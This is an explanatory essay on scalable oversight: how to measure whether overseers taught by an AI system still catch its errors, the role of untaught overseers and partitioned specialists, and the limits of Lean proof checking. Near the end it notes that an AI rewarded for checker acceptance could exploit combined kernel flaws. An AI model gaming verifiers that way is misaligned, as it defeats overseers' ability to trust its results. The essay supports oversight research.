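A hospital can measure a radiologist's catch rate directly by hiding known software errors among her ordinary cases. It could use old mammograms that the software passed even though they show a cancer that was diagnosed later. The share of these she disputed would be an estimate of her catch rate. The hospital would also need to include old mammograms that the software passed correctly, because otherwise a radiologist who disputed every result would score perfectly.

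A small test can detect a large loss. If she catches 20 of 50 hidden errors, her true rate is probably between about 28% and 54%, well below the 80% that the overseer in the example caught before learning from the system. Smaller losses are much harder to detect. To have a good chance of noticing a fall from 80% to 70%, the hospital would need about 290 hidden errors before her training and another 290 afterwards. It would probably have to combine the results of many radiologists, which would hide differences between them.

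The test errors have to be ones the system itself made. If the hospital invented them, for example by drawing artificial tumours on healthy images, it would measure the radiologist's general skill and could miss the mistakes she had learned from the software. The tests also have to be rare, because a radiologist who finds that every tenth image is a test will look harder than usual, and the hospital will overestimate how many errors she catches in ordinary work.

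Even a well-designed test probably gives too high a figure, because a hospital can only hide errors that somebody has found, and those are likely to be easier to notice than the rest. The hospital can correct for this by also testing a random sample of the cases that the system and the overseer both passed. In the 10,000-case example, the taught overseer leaves 9,600 cases unflagged, 300 of them errors. An outside test on 300 random cases from this group would find about nine errors, including kinds that nobody had thought to look for. This audit doesn't depend on anyone's expertise, but it needs an outside standard that people can apply to cases that look normal, and few women would agree to a biopsy for this purpose.

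### Keeping some overseers untaught

An organisation could also keep some overseers who have never learned from the system and pair them with overseers who have. This resembles double reading, except that the organisation deliberately chooses two readers who trained differently.

In the running example, the taught overseer misses 300 of the system's 500 errors and raises 200 false alarms. The untaught one misses 100 and raises 1,900 false alarms, so she is wrong about 20% of cases whether the system is right or wrong. Suppose both judge every case separately and a flag from either leads to a test. If their mistakes are unrelated among the system's errors, the untaught overseer will also miss 20% of the 300 errors that the taught one misses:

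300 × 0.2 = 60

False alarms are also unrelated in this calculation, so both overseers raise about 40 of the same ones:

200 + 1,900 − 40 = 2,060

The pair therefore misses 60 errors but raises 2,060 false alarms. Dividing the cases by who flags them shows where the benefit comes from.

| Who flags the case | System errors | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both overseers | 160 | 40 | 80% |
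| Only the taught overseer | 40 | 160 | 20% |
| Only the untaught overseer | 240 | 1,860 | 11% |

An organisation that can do only 400 tests gains nothing by adding the untaught overseer, because the best 400 flags to test are the ones the taught overseer already raises. If it can do only 200, it can start with the cases both overseers flag and find 160 errors, compared with about 100 if it picked at random from the taught overseer's flags. The large gain requires enough tests to also cover the cases that only the untaught overseer flags, which bring nearly eight false alarms for each extra error.

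The figure of 60 assumes that the two overseers miss errors independently, which will often be false. Some of the 300 errors the taught overseer misses are probably on cases that are hard for everyone. If the untaught overseer misses 30% of those 300 and 5% of the other 200, she still misses 100 in total, but the pair misses 90. If all 100 of her misses are among the 300, adding the taught overseer catches nothing extra. An organisation can measure how much their misses overlap by giving both overseers the same hidden test errors.

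Untaught overseers may not stay untaught. People absorb a bias from repeatedly seeing a system's answers, even if they judge each case first, so the organisation would have to hide the answers from them permanently and teach them with results from an outside standard. Colleagues can also pass on what they have learned from the system. In the experiment where people and machines played a network game, some people still used the machines' strategy several generations after the machines had gone. Keeping a separate line of teachers and textbooks would be expensive, and the untaught overseers might reasonably object to being denied a tool that would make them better at their jobs.

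The bigger difficulty is that an untaught overseer may be useless on problems she doesn't understand. If she can only guess, she disputes half of the system's right answers as well as half of its errors, so she fails Goldman's condition. The pair would miss 150 errors instead of 300, but the organisation would do just as well by testing half of all cases at random. If she flags nothing because she can't follow the question, she adds nothing. Untaught overseers are therefore most useful on work that people did well before the system existed and least useful on work that only the system can do.

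### Specialists who rule out answers

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* proposes a way to use people who understand only part of a problem. Each possible answer to a multiple-choice question belongs to one specialist's field. For each question, the organisers pick one of these specialists at random and ask her only whether the answer in her field is correct. If she says yes, they have the right answer, and if she says no, they have ruled out a wrong one. A cardiologist, for example, may be able to say that a patient's illness is not a heart disease without knowing what it is.

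The "no" replies are enough to estimate how often an AI system is right. Let *K* be the number of options and *q* the share of these questions on which the system avoids the option that the specialist ruled out. The estimate is

accuracy = (*K* − 1) · *q* − (*K* − 2)

Suppose there are four options and the system chooses the ruled-out one 5% of the time. Only wrong answers can match the ruled-out option, and one in three of them will, because the specialist was equally likely to rule out any of the three wrong options. The system must therefore be wrong three times as often as it chooses the ruled-out option, or 15% of the time. The formula gives the same result, an accuracy of 3 × 0.95 − 2 = 0.85.

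This information is weaker than full answers, so the organisers need 1 + (*K* − 2)/accuracy times as many questions for the same precision, or about 3.4 times as many in this example. The paper used the method to estimate the accuracy of language models on existing tests, including financial and medical ones, without an answer key. Using the estimate as a score to guide the automatic design of AI agents also improved the agents' performance.

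To catch individual errors, a hospital could ask a specialist in the relevant field to check the system's answer. If the system diagnoses a heart disease, a cardiologist checks whether the diagnosis is possible. She can do this with what she already knows, so she doesn't need to learn anything from the system.

The estimate relies on specialists being right about their own fields. Suppose they learned from the system and wrongly confirm 60% of its mistaken diagnoses in those fields. The estimate then rises from 85% to about 94%, although the system is no better. Even when all the specialists are right, they can be of little help if a problem arises between fields, such as a reaction between a heart medicine and a cancer medicine. Some superhuman problems may also have no options that match anybody's field.

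### Proofs that software can check

In mathematics, a simple program can sometimes do the part of the checking that would otherwise depend on the overseers' expertise. A formal proof spells out every step down to the basic rules of logic, as Hales explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). Lean is a program that checks such proofs. Its core, the kernel, accepts a proof only if each step follows the rules. People used to write formal proofs by hand, and one for the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, in 13 million lines that nobody could read through.

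The following month, OpenAI announced an AI refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of whether any choice of true or false for *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions with three variables each. As Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), it states that for some fixed *c* > 0, every method of solving 3-SAT needs 2^(*cn*) steps. OpenAI's paper gives a method in which the exponent grows only in proportion to

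*n* · log log *n* / √(log *n*)

This eventually falls below *cn* for any fixed *c*, so the hypothesis is false. The refutation came with a Lean proof of a slightly weaker bound.

A mathematician who learned everything she knows about the subject from OpenAI's model can still rely on this check. If the model taught her to accept a false step, she might approve it in an ordinary paper, but Lean would reject it because what she learned doesn't affect how Lean applies the rules.

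It can still affect how she reads the theorem. Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but a person has to confirm that the statement means what it is supposed to mean. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. A natural way to write this in Lean lets the numbers be zero, which makes the statement false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

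People would notice that mistake because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone added a condition that no numbers can meet, the statement would be true whatever its conclusion, and Lean would accept a proof of it.

The proof may also establish less than the headline result. According to Xena, 290 of the papers in a large release by OpenAI came with Lean code, and in around 38 of these the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to settle an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily be misled.

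Checking a statement usually takes far less work than checking a proof, but it can still take a lot. The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, another huge theorem, depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Xena doesn't mention anyone who claims to have carefully checked the most intricate ones. If mathematicians learn what these objects are from the system that wrote the definitions, a wrong definition may look right to them. Human-checked libraries of definitions are a good safeguard against this.

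In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (the Exponential Time Hypothesis), Szeider checked the Lean statement and found that it correctly expresses the intended result, with the weaker bound. He also worked out that the new method tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, so it would save no time on any problem that fits in a computer's memory. The paper does not mention this. Even with a valid proof of a correct statement, someone still had to think to ask about practical use. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the manuscripts as "raw research data" and asks outside experts to organise groups to understand them. Two of the three experts who will study this refutation introduced the hypothesis in 1999, long before they could have learned the subject from an AI.

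The checker can have faults too. In July 2026, Lean (2026) released a fix for a kernel flaw that let a malicious program get any false statement accepted. A separately written checker did not have this flaw, but it had an unrelated one, and the researcher who discovered the kernel flaw showed that a single proof could exploit both. A proof is unlikely to trigger both flaws by accident, but an AI system rewarded whenever the checkers accept its proof has more incentive to find such a combination.

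### Quality and safety

Most of what overseers judge has no checker like Lean, though some parts of it could. Lean began in 2013 as a project for proving that code is correct, according to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). A company might prove, for example, that a program never deletes files outside a certain folder. An overseer then doesn't have to judge whether it does, so whatever she learned from an AI system can't affect that result.

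But nobody knows how to write a formal definition of good medical advice, or of misleading a user, that captures what people mean. A company can prove only narrower properties, and a person has to decide whether those are the ones that matter. If she learned from the system that a certain kind of action is harmless, she may leave it off the list of things the program must never do, and the program could then do harm even if the proof is flawless.
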